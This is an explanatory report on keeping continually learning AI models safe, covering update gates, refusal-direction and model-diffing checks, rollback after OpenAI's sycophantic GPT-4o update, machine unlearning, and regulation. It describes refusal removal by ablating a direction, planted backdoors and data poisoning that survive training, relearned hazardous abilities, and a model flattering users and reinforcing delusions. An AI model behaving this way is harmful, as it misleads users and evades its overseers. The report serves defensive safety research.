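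Selection is harder to prevent. A gate with 80% power to detect a doubling of harmful compliance still has a 20% chance of passing a checkpoint with that flaw. If the developer responds to each failure by retraining with slightly different settings, and five versions are equally bad, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. This can happen even if no model has seen the test questions, because the developer keeps the version that happens to do well on them. A second set of prompts, not used to choose checkpoints, would expose some of these false passes. Chan lists cheap, frequent tests that models don't adapt to among the open problems.

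### Checking the mechanism behind refusals

Testers can only sample a model's answers. Barez proposes that they also check the parts of the network that produce its refusals. If researchers had identified 50 internal features behind refusal, they could examine those 50 after every update without searching through countless prompts. They might also find damage before it affected behaviour. Barez calls this differential interpretability and describes it as a gap in research, because existing methods assume that the network does not change.

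#### The refusal direction

The most studied candidate is the refusal direction. Researchers record a model's activations as it reads harmful requests and as it reads harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

If the averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1) in a network with only two units, r would be (3, 0). Removing the direction r from a model's activations often stops the model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 open models, but later researchers have argued that refusal depends on several directions or on something more spread out.

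Researchers check whether an update has moved the direction r by computing the cosine of the angle between the old r and the new one. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If r moved from (3, 0) to (3, 3), the cosine would be 0.71.

Studies differ on how well the refusal direction survives training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked it while three models were trained to follow instructions and found that it drifted gradually in all of them, fastest at the beginning and strongly in the layers near the output. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared successive released checkpoints of OLMo, an open model. It found a working refusal direction after the first stage of fine-tuning, and the direction stayed closely aligned with the final one through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

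A model can also have more than one such direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models with a method that produced several. In each finished model, seven or eight of the directions found during training were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. If some of them work independently, the model might still refuse harmful requests after one is damaged. But all the later updates were part of the same safety training, so the result does not show that the directions would survive months of updates from ordinary work.

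It is harder to tell whether a model with an intact direction is safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured both the direction and the model's safety in the same experiment, averaging over three task orders. The table shows their results for Mistral.

| Training | Cosine with the original refusal direction | Harmful requests obeyed | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
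| None (original model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| New tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| New tasks, plus practice on written refusals and helpful answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| New tasks, plus matching the original model's scores (DER) | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Both kinds of practice | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |

The direction moved almost equally far in the models that complied with the most and the fewest harmful requests. An alarm based on the cosine would not have distinguished between them, and it would not have flagged the DER version, which complied with nearly half the requests.

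In Llama, the refusal mechanism itself seems to have changed. Removing the model's own refusal direction eliminated 71% of its refusals after training with DER, but only 6% after practice on written examples. The second version refused practically every harmful request, so its refusals must have depended mostly on something other than the direction the researchers extracted. The experiments used only one layer in each model and 60 prompts for the removal test, but they are enough to show that one direction cannot serve as a general measure of safety.

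A simpler internal measure is the probability that a reply begins with a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* estimated it for five models from 22 typical openings. Harmful fine-tuning cut the probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, while a defence called SafeHold kept it at 0.34–0.77. The probability can shift slightly before the model's visible answer changes, so measuring it might take fewer prompts than counting harmful replies. However, it covers only the opening, and a model can begin with an apology and then help anyway.

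#### Searching for changes nobody expected

Checking the refusal direction won't detect flattery or goblins. Model diffing is a broader approach in which researchers compare the internals of two models to find whatever has changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends it for finding "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing test covers and that an update gate would therefore miss.

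A crosscoder is a common tool for comparing two checkpoints of a model. This small network learns to describe the activations of both checkpoints with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. If a feature is strong in the new checkpoint and nearly absent in the old one, researchers look at the texts that activate it and guess what it stands for. They can then strengthen or suppress the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

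Standard crosscoders have trouble with small updates, which are what a learning product mostly receives. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to focus the tool on directions that differ between the two models. They tested it on ten models with one to nine billion weights that researchers had deliberately taught something narrow, such as a false fact or a secret word. It reliably found directions that caused the new behaviour. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, an older way of extracting features, but only matched simpler methods that don't use them.

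*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) is also encouraging, since it found that researchers can detect such training in the differences between two models' activations. But narrow training in a test model is a favourable case for detection. A night of updates from thousands of programmers would leave many overlapping traces, most of them harmless.

Researchers also have to establish that the update caused a difference. A feature may look new only because they gave the new model different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a way to separate the two explanations. Researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on the old model with its usual data. They then adjust it in stages, using the old model with the new data, the new model with the old data, and finally the new model with the new data. If a feature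 already changes when the old model processes the new data, the update cannot have caused that change.

These experiments cover single rounds of fine-tuning or a handful of checkpoints, while Composer can go through as many checkpoints in a day as there are in OLMo's whole published sequence. Someone also has to interpret the list of features that each comparison produces. So for now, model diffing would be more useful in the monthly review than in a five-hour gate. Testers could compare the latest checkpoint with the reference, look at the features that changed most, and write new behavioural tests for any that seem worrying.

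## Undoing an update

Suppose CodeBot starts to recommend switching off a security check. Its developer can restore a state saved before the problem began, remove the influence of the data that caused it, or train the model further until the behaviour stops. Restoring also brings back any faults the old model had. Removal aims to produce the model CodeBot would have become without the bad data. Further training changes the model's behaviour but may leave what it learned from the bad data in place.

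### What a developer has to save

Restoring a system takes more than a copy of its weights. CodeBot's behaviour also depends on its memory store and its configuration, which includes standing instructions, tools and the rules for fetching notes. Restoring only an old checkpoint would combine it with today's notes, and nobody has tested that combination.

If training is to continue from the restored checkpoint, the developer also needs the optimiser state from the same moment. AdamW and similar optimisers keep a running average m of past gradients and use it to choose the next step. With a common setting, each new gradient g changes the average like this:

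m ← 0.9m + 0.1g.

A bad gradient's share of the optimiser's running average of gradients shrinks by a tenth at each later step, so about 35% of it is left after ten steps. If a developer restores old weights but keeps the current optimiser state, the first new updates would push the model back towards the change that the rollback removed.

Removing one item by repeating the training without it requires still more: the data, its exact order, the random seeds, the learning rates, and the same software and hardware. The records of the order, seeds and learning rates are small. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged all three for a short training run of a model with 2.8 billion weights, and the log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

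Storing checkpoints is the most expensive part of being able to undo an update. A full copy of Composer takes up about a terabyte, so keeping all 146 checkpoints from a month would take 146 terabytes. If Cursor stored one full copy and then only the differences, each a twentieth the size of a full copy, it would need about eight terabytes. Storing optimiser states would add to either figure.

Further training needs the least preparation. The developer must have examples of the behaviour it wants and, ideally, the reference checkpoint's answers for comparison.

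Some systems restore checkpoints automatically. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes software that retrains small models on data from live use and keeps the previous checkpoint whenever the new one does worse. When the data contained deliberate errors, the software scored 43 percentage points higher than simple retraining on a trivia test, partly because it also identified and excluded bad examples. Automatic rollback protects a model only from faults that its tests measure and that show up immediately.

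### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and restored an earlier version, a rollback that is unusually well documented. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company announced the rollback and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second account, on 2 May, it pointed to the combined effect of several changes, including a new reward for thumbs up, changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI now says it was wrong to trust the trial users over the doubts of some expert testers.

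The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI revised the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, and the product had 500 million weekly users.

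OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing, and that it might let volunteers try some updates before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It now promises to announce even small updates and to list their known limitations.

Conditions for this rollback were favourable. Users noticed the fault within days, a single release had caused it, and the previous version had been in use the week before. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in almost a year, so going back one version discarded little. A product that updates every five hours would update four or five more times during a 24-hour restoration, unless its developer stopped the learning first.

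### How reversible each kind of update is

#### Notes that rest on other notes

Learning stored as text is the easiest kind to undo. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) points out that developers can save, compare, roll back and delete text memories like any other files, which is far less practical with the weights of a large model. This argument holds when CodeBot's only record of a false claim is one line in a file.

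Agents often write new notes from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) studied mem0, a memory system in which a language model reads related memories before it writes new ones. In one test, the model produced 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. A false statement in one of those turns could become a stored fact and then part of a summary, and deleting the original message would leave both in place. Databases, search indexes and backups keep further copies. Version 2.2.1 of mem0 also writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

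Saved procedures can also remain available after someone removes the source they came from, according to *MEMOREPAIR* (2026). If CodeBot had turned the false claim into a routine for setting up new projects, it could keep using that routine. Asking the agent to forget does not solve this either. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) introduced a benchmark for such requests and found that people could still retrieve and extract deleted information.

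Provenance records are one remedy. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes tracking which earlier messages each new one depends on, so that a deletion can follow the links. The same links would help a developer find affected answers and actions, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes. However, a list of what was in the context window shows only what could have influenced a new note. If CodeBot had 50 notes in its context when it wrote a summary, deleting everything connected to one bad note might erase a lot of good material. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the reliability of linked deletion as an open question.

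A mistaken correction can erase a correct note. Suppose CodeBot misunderstands a programmer and replaces "indent with tabs" with "indent with spaces". If the memory system overwrites entries, the correct note is lost. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system that keeps each replaced value and its history but shows the agent only the current value. In the paper's tests, the system recovered from all the wrong updates of this kind. But a store that keeps every old value also keeps information that people wanted erased, so it has to treat "this is out of date" and "delete this" as different requests.

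There is little evidence on how well any of this works after a real fault. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, all from 2025 or later. No work in the survey reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required.

#### Adapters and merged weights

An operator can remove a separate adapter exactly by no longer adding its product BA to the base matrix W₀, which training never changed.

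This is no longer enough once later training has built on the adapter. Suppose CodeBot's developer trains a second adapter while the first is active:

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

The developer trained the second adapter on a model that already contained the first, B₁A₁. Removing only B₁A₁ leaves a combination that nobody trained or tested, and the second adapter may still carry some of the first one's influence. The developer has to remove both to be certain that this influence is gone.

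To undo a merge exactly, the developer needs a saved copy of W₀. Subtracting the adapter may not restore the original weights, because computers round the results. With three significant figures, for example, 9.99 + 0.05 becomes 10.0, and subtracting 0.05 then gives 9.95 instead of 9.99. Cursor's live updates to Composer change the main weights directly, so undoing them also means restoring a checkpoint.

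| Route | How to undo a change | What must still exist | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Delete entries or restore an earlier store | The earlier store, or links between entries | Summaries, procedures and backups that contain the same claim |
| Separate adapter | Stop using it | The base model | Its influence on adapters trained later |
| Merged adapter or live reinforcement learning | Restore a checkpoint | A full copy from before the change | Nothing in the weights, but later learning is lost |
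| Memory that updates during inference | Discard the altered memory network | The network's starting weights | Any altered copies the operator saved |
| Direct self-editing | Reverse the edit, or restore the weights | The edit and often the original weights | Later changes that built on the edit |

How to undo the update in the last row depends on the edit. In the Illinois experiments, one program added 0.5 to certain settings, and another program could reverse this by subtracting 0.5. The repair that capped extreme values overwrote the original numbers, so restoring them required a saved copy.

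### A bad lesson found a week later

Suppose CodeBot trains every evening on 10,000 items and saves its weights and optimiser state afterwards. On day 3, the items include a popular tutorial that recommends switching off the security check. On day 10, after that evening's update, the developer traces the bad advice to the tutorial, but by then eight updates either include the tutorial or build on an update that does.

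| | Return to day 2 | Replay days 3 to 10 without the tutorial | Unlearn the tutorial from the day 10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is lost | Eight days of learning, about 80,000 items | The tutorial and any later items it affected, if the developer can find them | Possibly related skills, such as correct advice about security checks |
| Cost | Loading and testing an old checkpoint | Eight days' worth of training, then testing | Usually much less training, but more testing |
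| What remains uncertain | Whether day 3 was really when the problem began | Whether data from days 4 to 10 carries the same lesson | Whether the lesson has gone or is only hidden |

The developer can combine the first two options by returning to day 2 at once, which stops the bad advice, and replaying the other days in the background. Until the replay finishes, users lose every correction made since day 2, including any security fixes. If those corrections are important, a temporary instruction like the one OpenAI used on Sunday night might be a better first step.

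Replay without the tutorial cannot remove all of its influence, however much computing power is available. From day 4 onwards, CodeBot's suggestions reflected the tutorial, and programmers copied some of them into files from which it later learned. Those copies remain in the training data. The problem is worse with reinforcement learning from live use, because the recorded reactions are to the contaminated model's suggestions. A clean model would have made different suggestions and received different reactions, which nobody can now collect.

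#### How exact a replay can be

Abdullah X shows that a replay can be exact when the training data is fixed. When the system reaches a deleted item, it substitutes a blank with zero weight, so every other item keeps its position and random seed. Closing the gap instead would move later items into different batches and lead to different weights. For models of up to 2.8 billion weights, the replayed model matched a separate run of the same procedure in every bit, including the optimiser state. Each experiment used a single graphics processor. Large companies train on many at once, which makes it harder to reproduce a run exactly.

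The cost depends on the earliest deleted item, since training has to restart before it. If m deleted items fall at random positions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about

m / (m + 1).

Replaying a training run from the earliest removed item repeats, on average, half the run for one randomly placed item and 95% for 20. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the data from the largest model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. CodeBot's developer would have to repeat eight of the ten days to remove the tutorial alone, and all ten if day 1's data also contained a bad item.

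### What counts as unlearning

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for several things. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve it for removing a specified subset of the training data so that the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained without that subset. Teaching a model to refuse certain questions or answer them differently does not meet this standard.

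One example is a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. After "unlearning", the model may stop repeating those solutions but still use the reasoning it learned from them to solve other problems. A test that checks only whether the model can answer the original questions would miss this. Such a test can also be too strict, since a model that never saw the solutions might still answer some of the questions correctly.

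*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removing the influence of data from suppressing outputs. The reason for the change determines which one CodeBot's developer needs. If a customer withdraws its private code, the developer has to remove that code's influence. If CodeBot gives dangerous advice, reliably suppressing it might be enough, provided the suppression lasts as the model keeps learning.

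#### Exact removal by dividing the data

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known exact method, SISA, which limits how far each item's influence can spread. The developer trains separate models on separate parts of the data, called shards, and combines their answers, as in the certified defence against poisoning. Each shard is divided into slices. The developer trains the shard's model on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving a checkpoint after each stage.

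Suppose there are ten shards of five slices each, and the bad item is in slice 4 of one shard. The developer returns that shard's model to the checkpoint after slice 3 and repeats the last two stages without the item. The first of these stages covers four slices and the second covers five, for a total of nine of the 15 slice passes in the shard's full training, or 6% of the original work across all ten shards.

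The saving disappears when requests are spread across many shards. Ten random requests would affect six or seven of the ten shards on average, and if every shard has a request in its first slice, the developer has to retrain everything. The developer also has to run all ten models for each answer.

S³T, a method by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, uses adapters to reduce the computation needed to remove data. The researchers train the adapters in different layers on successive slices of the data, so each adapter depends only on the slices used so far. If someone deletes an item from the third of five slices, the operator switches off the third, fourth and fifth adapters and keeps using the first two. To preserve more of the training, the researchers train several copies with the slices in different orders and use whichever copy the deletion affects least. They tested this with models of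 up to 13 billion weights.

Each day's data would be a natural slice for CodeBot, but the days arrive in a fixed order, so the developer can't train a copy on day 10 first. Dividing the stream by account would work better. With ten adapters, each trained on a tenth of the accounts, the developer could replay eight days for one adapter using about a tenth of the compute of a full replay. The bad lesson could still have reached the other adapters through files that CodeBot helped write.

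#### Approximate removal

Approximate methods change the finished model instead of repeating its training. The simplest is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, the reverse of ordinary training. If it goes too far, it damages the model's other abilities.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, try to limit that damage by changing each step to

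θ ← θ + ηG⁻¹∇L_F,

where L_F is the loss on the material to forget and the matrix G measures how sensitive the model's other outputs are to changes in the weights. Suppose that forgetting calls for equal changes to two weights, but the other outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first. Multiplying by G⁻¹ makes the change to the second weight 100 times as large as the change to the first. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this method takes some account of how weights act together.

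The method, K-FADE, suppressed unwanted outputs with fewer side effects than earlier methods, and on a standard test it came closer to the behaviour of a retrained model. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the influence is gone. Later fine-tuning weakened the effect, but the developer could often restore it by reapplying the saved change. This is useful for a model that trains every night, although each repetition would need testing.

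*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports an encouraging result on a narrower problem, removing the effect of poisoned examples from models that summarise text. The method looks for poisoned examples among those with the most influence on the model, then uses gradient ascent to undo their effect. This largely removed the planted behaviour and preserved the quality of ordinary summaries. But these models only summarised text and had trained on at most 30,000 examples, of which 5% to 20% were poisoned. A few poisoned examples in months of mixed conversations would be harder to find.

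### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Much of what models appear to forget comes back after a little more training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested six common unlearning methods on a model with six billion weights. One reduced accuracy on the material it was meant to remove from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on its settings. A single round of fine-tuning on that material brought accuracy back to about 77%.

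Training on the removed material is a severe test, since even a model that had never seen it would learn something from it. A model retrained without the material is therefore a useful baseline, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes one. Models treated with three older methods recovered the knowledge rapidly. The paper's new method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining, which suggests that some of the original learning remained.

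If a model regains knowledge after training on unrelated data, that is stronger evidence that the knowledge was only hidden. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes work by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that a method called RMU had apparently removed. One explanation is that unlearning can leave a model in a state where small changes to its weights reverse the unlearning. Researchers have had some success in making unlearning more resistant to such changes.

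A removal method can score well at first but do worse after the model is trained further. On the smallest of three removal tasks with a model of three billion weights, *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting and retained quality, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. Both methods did worse when the researchers trained the models on the forgotten material again.

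In most of this research, relearning is an attack or a stress test, but in a model that keeps learning it can happen during ordinary training. CodeBot trains on thousands of new items the evening after its developer makes it unlearn the tutorial. Some may repeat the same bad advice, and even unrelated items may be enough to revive it. The developer therefore has to test for the old behaviour after every update.

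Xu and colleagues tested repeated unlearning with up to 100 removal requests in a row. Some settings ruined the model's performance on everything, and further training could not repair it. One case looked like lasting, targeted removal, but they describe that outcome as exceptionally hard to achieve. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* adds that a model can learn to treat words from the removed material as a signal to answer badly. After unlearning the tutorial, CodeBot might give worse answers to any question that mentions the security check.

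#### Repair by ordinary training

Instead of unlearning, a developer could keep training the model on good data and hope that this eventually removes the unwanted behaviour. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted weakened only slowly with clean training. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026), planted behaviour stayed highly active through fine-tuning on three different tasks in turn. When the first stage was extended to 3,000 steps, the behaviour still appeared in 72% of tests.

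A defence that penalised updates towards unsafe behaviour reduced this to zero, while the model refused 5.2% of harmless requests. The defence used examples of the released model's safe behaviour. Its success suggests that a repair has to target the fault, or at least the kind of behaviour involved, and that giving the model more ordinary work is a poor substitute.

#### Lessons stored in two places

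After unlearning, an agent can relearn the material from its own notes. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied three unlearning methods to two models with eight billion weights each, then connected the models to a memory store. The memory improved their answers about the material they were meant to forget in five of the six cases.

Cleaning only the notes has the same weakness, because the model can write the lesson down again from its weights. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls this backflow and proposes cleaning the notes and weights together. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as promising in a controlled prototype with 2,000 memory entries, but unproven across agents with different owners. The approach might also fail when an old copy reconnects, for example if a laptop that was offline during the clean-up puts the deleted note back into a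 team's shared store.

### What no rollback restores

Even a perfect restoration affects only the system. Suppose programmers accept 100,000 of CodeBot's suggestions a day, and the tutorial caused one in a thousand to contain a security flaw. In the seven days before the developer found the problem, about 700 flawed pieces of code would have entered customers' programs. Returning CodeBot to day 2 fixes none of them. To warn the right customers, the developer needs a record of which checkpoint produced each suggestion. An agent that can act by itself may also have deleted files or sent messages that nobody can take back.

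People may also have acted on what they read. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the withdrawn GPT-4o update sometimes supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI acknowledges that the update encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how many people this affected. The notes the assistant saved while the update was live could also carry some of the flattery into conversations with the restored model.

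Old copies also limit what a developer can undo. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users often keep earlier versions that it can't recall. The developer's own copies create a conflict between recovery and privacy, because the checkpoints that make rollback possible also contain whatever someone later asks the developer to delete. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a person with access to the model from before and after an exact removal could recover more of the deleted text than someone with only the earlier model. A developer may therefore have to destroy old checkpoints after a deletion request and lose the ability to roll back to them.

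Finally, other models may have learned from the faulty one. OpenAI mentions in its second account that it trains its models partly on responses written by existing models. If the faulty model's answers enter such a dataset, the fault can reappear in a model that never received the bad update. Even answers with no visible trace of the fault could pass it on through subliminal learning. The developer would have to exclude everything the faulty checkpoint wrote, which it can do only if it recorded at the time which checkpoint wrote each answer.

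## Rules for systems that change after approval

A developer that can test, monitor and reverse its own updates may still need a regulator's permission to release them. Regulators usually approve one version of a product, based on evidence about that version. Continual learning leaves no natural boundary between versions, so the regulator has to choose one. A model that changes every five hours would need 1,752 approvals a year if every change to the weights counted as a new version, but only one approval if a version lasted until the product's name changed.

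Other legal tools also assume a fixed product, as Barez notes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits, goes out of date as the model learns. Liability law relies on tracing harm to a decision that somebody made, but investigators may be unable to tell whether the original training, the later learning or both caused the harm. An auditor who examines the model only before release learns little about its later condition.

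A regulator can avoid choosing a boundary by approving both the product and the method for changing it. The oldest worked example is in medical device regulation.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before they go on sale. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception. If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

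FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that such a plan should contain: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The current edition, dated August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

One hypothetical example in the 2024 edition is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The description of modifications states this goal and requires the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, to stay within a set margin of the original device's. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each planned change and of all the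 changes together.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the latest existing version. Like comparison with a reference checkpoint, this keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed. Congress applied similar reasoning to rival products by requiring a manufacturer that seeks clearance based on equivalence to a device already on sale to compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

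The manufacturer must keep test data away from the people who develop the model. If it reuses a test set, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about that set. Update gates have the same selection problem. If a new version fails and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized.

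#### What falls outside a plan

A manufacturer cannot use a plan to change what the device is for, and the FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. In one example, software analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. The plan lets the manufacturer extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. Using a thermal camera would require a new application, and so would selling the software directly to patients.

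The method also has to match the plan. In one example, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it promised. It needs a new application even though the plan covered the change itself.

The second part of the intensive care example is more relevant to general-purpose models. After retraining, the software can also predict that a patient will become unstable, a new ability that nobody had planned. The manufacturer needs a new application because it wants to advertise this ability. CodeBot's developer would not want to advertise that CodeBot had become better at breaking into computers. A rule that depends on the seller's claims about a product is therefore weak protection against abilities the seller would rather not mention.

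#### Devices that update themselves

The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs its own updates. It suggests that manufacturers limit the range of such updates and discuss them with its staff early. Manufacturers must also state in the plan whether all devices will change together or each hospital's device will adapt separately, and how often. The FDA mentions rollback only in an appendix, where it asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version.

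There is little sign that anyone has used a plan for software that releases its own updates. In all six worked examples in the guidance, the manufacturer makes and tests the change itself. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after it goes on sale, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and describes marketed devices as generally locked. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns manufacturers that a plan does not give them blanket permission for autonomous learning.

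Manufacturers use plans for retraining under human control. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets on patients whose data was not used in training, and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups. This is good evidence that the FDA's method works for one update to a device with one narrow task. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work for a model that writes free text and changes several times a day.

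Slow deterioration is also hard for the FDA to detect. According to *AEGIS*, the agency's database of harmful events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy because no one has to report it.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements.

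Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a learning system that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation.

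The Act's approach to planned changes resembles the FDA's plan, but with much less detail and often no outside reviewer. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own system, so it can both write and approve the list of planned changes.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Hiring software that learns from recruiters' choices is a clear case, because its own rankings affected those choices. OpenAI's goblins fit the wording less easily, since a verbal habit may not count as a bias. The article also requires measures against data poisoning.

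Drift is unplanned, so detecting it depends on monitoring. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to check that it still complies. Article 12 requires the system to keep logs that help identify a possible substantial modification. If hiring software gradually becomes too inaccurate to meet the requirements, these provisions should reveal the problem, provided that the monitoring plan covers the right aspects of performance.

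The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that updating a medical device in Europe may trigger a new assessment, and that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a model that does not change. The reform would add change control plans to EU device law, but these would cover only changes that manufacturers can anticipate when they apply. Manufacturers of the most innovative devices often cannot anticipate those changes.

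#### General-purpose models

An ordinary coding assistant is not on the Act's high-risk list. It is more likely to fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and whose requirements include documentation. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model remains the same model through any changes its original provider makes after the main training run, so the provider's duties continue through every update.

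A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Suppose CodeBot's developer starts from another company's open model, and each update uses 0.02% of the original computing power. No single update would make the developer a provider, but if the updates count together, it would become one after 1,667 of them, or about 11 months.

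Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, harmless mathematics training undid a model's refusals using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to create the model.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model could in principle cross the threshold after release.

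A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

A company could choose a test that no five-hour update would meet, but it would have to publish the test, and the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. Whether this restrains a company depends on how precisely it words the test. The state could enforce "any rise of one percentage point over the last reported version" much more easily than "a meaningful change in capability".

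### What companies promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company intends to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its risk assessments cover released models and, in some cases, models used internally, because of concern that these might get around human oversight. Internal use matters here because unrestricted learning may start there.

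Companies' voluntary frameworks also set out when a model needs new tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that companies typically planned evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. The exact trigger matters a lot when updates are frequent. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. At 0.02% per update, CodeBot would take 5,000 updates, or nearly three years, to reach that point.

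An October 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy had a trigger that suits small updates better. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. CodeBot would still go through 876 updates in six months, but it would at least reach the trigger. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. This rule is partly circular, because the company has to measure the gain before it knows whether the update needed an evaluation.

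All these triggers detect increases in ability. If CodeBot stopped refusing malware requests without getting any better at programming, it might not set off any of them.

#### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting, and its author must be able to defend it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs as well as finished products.

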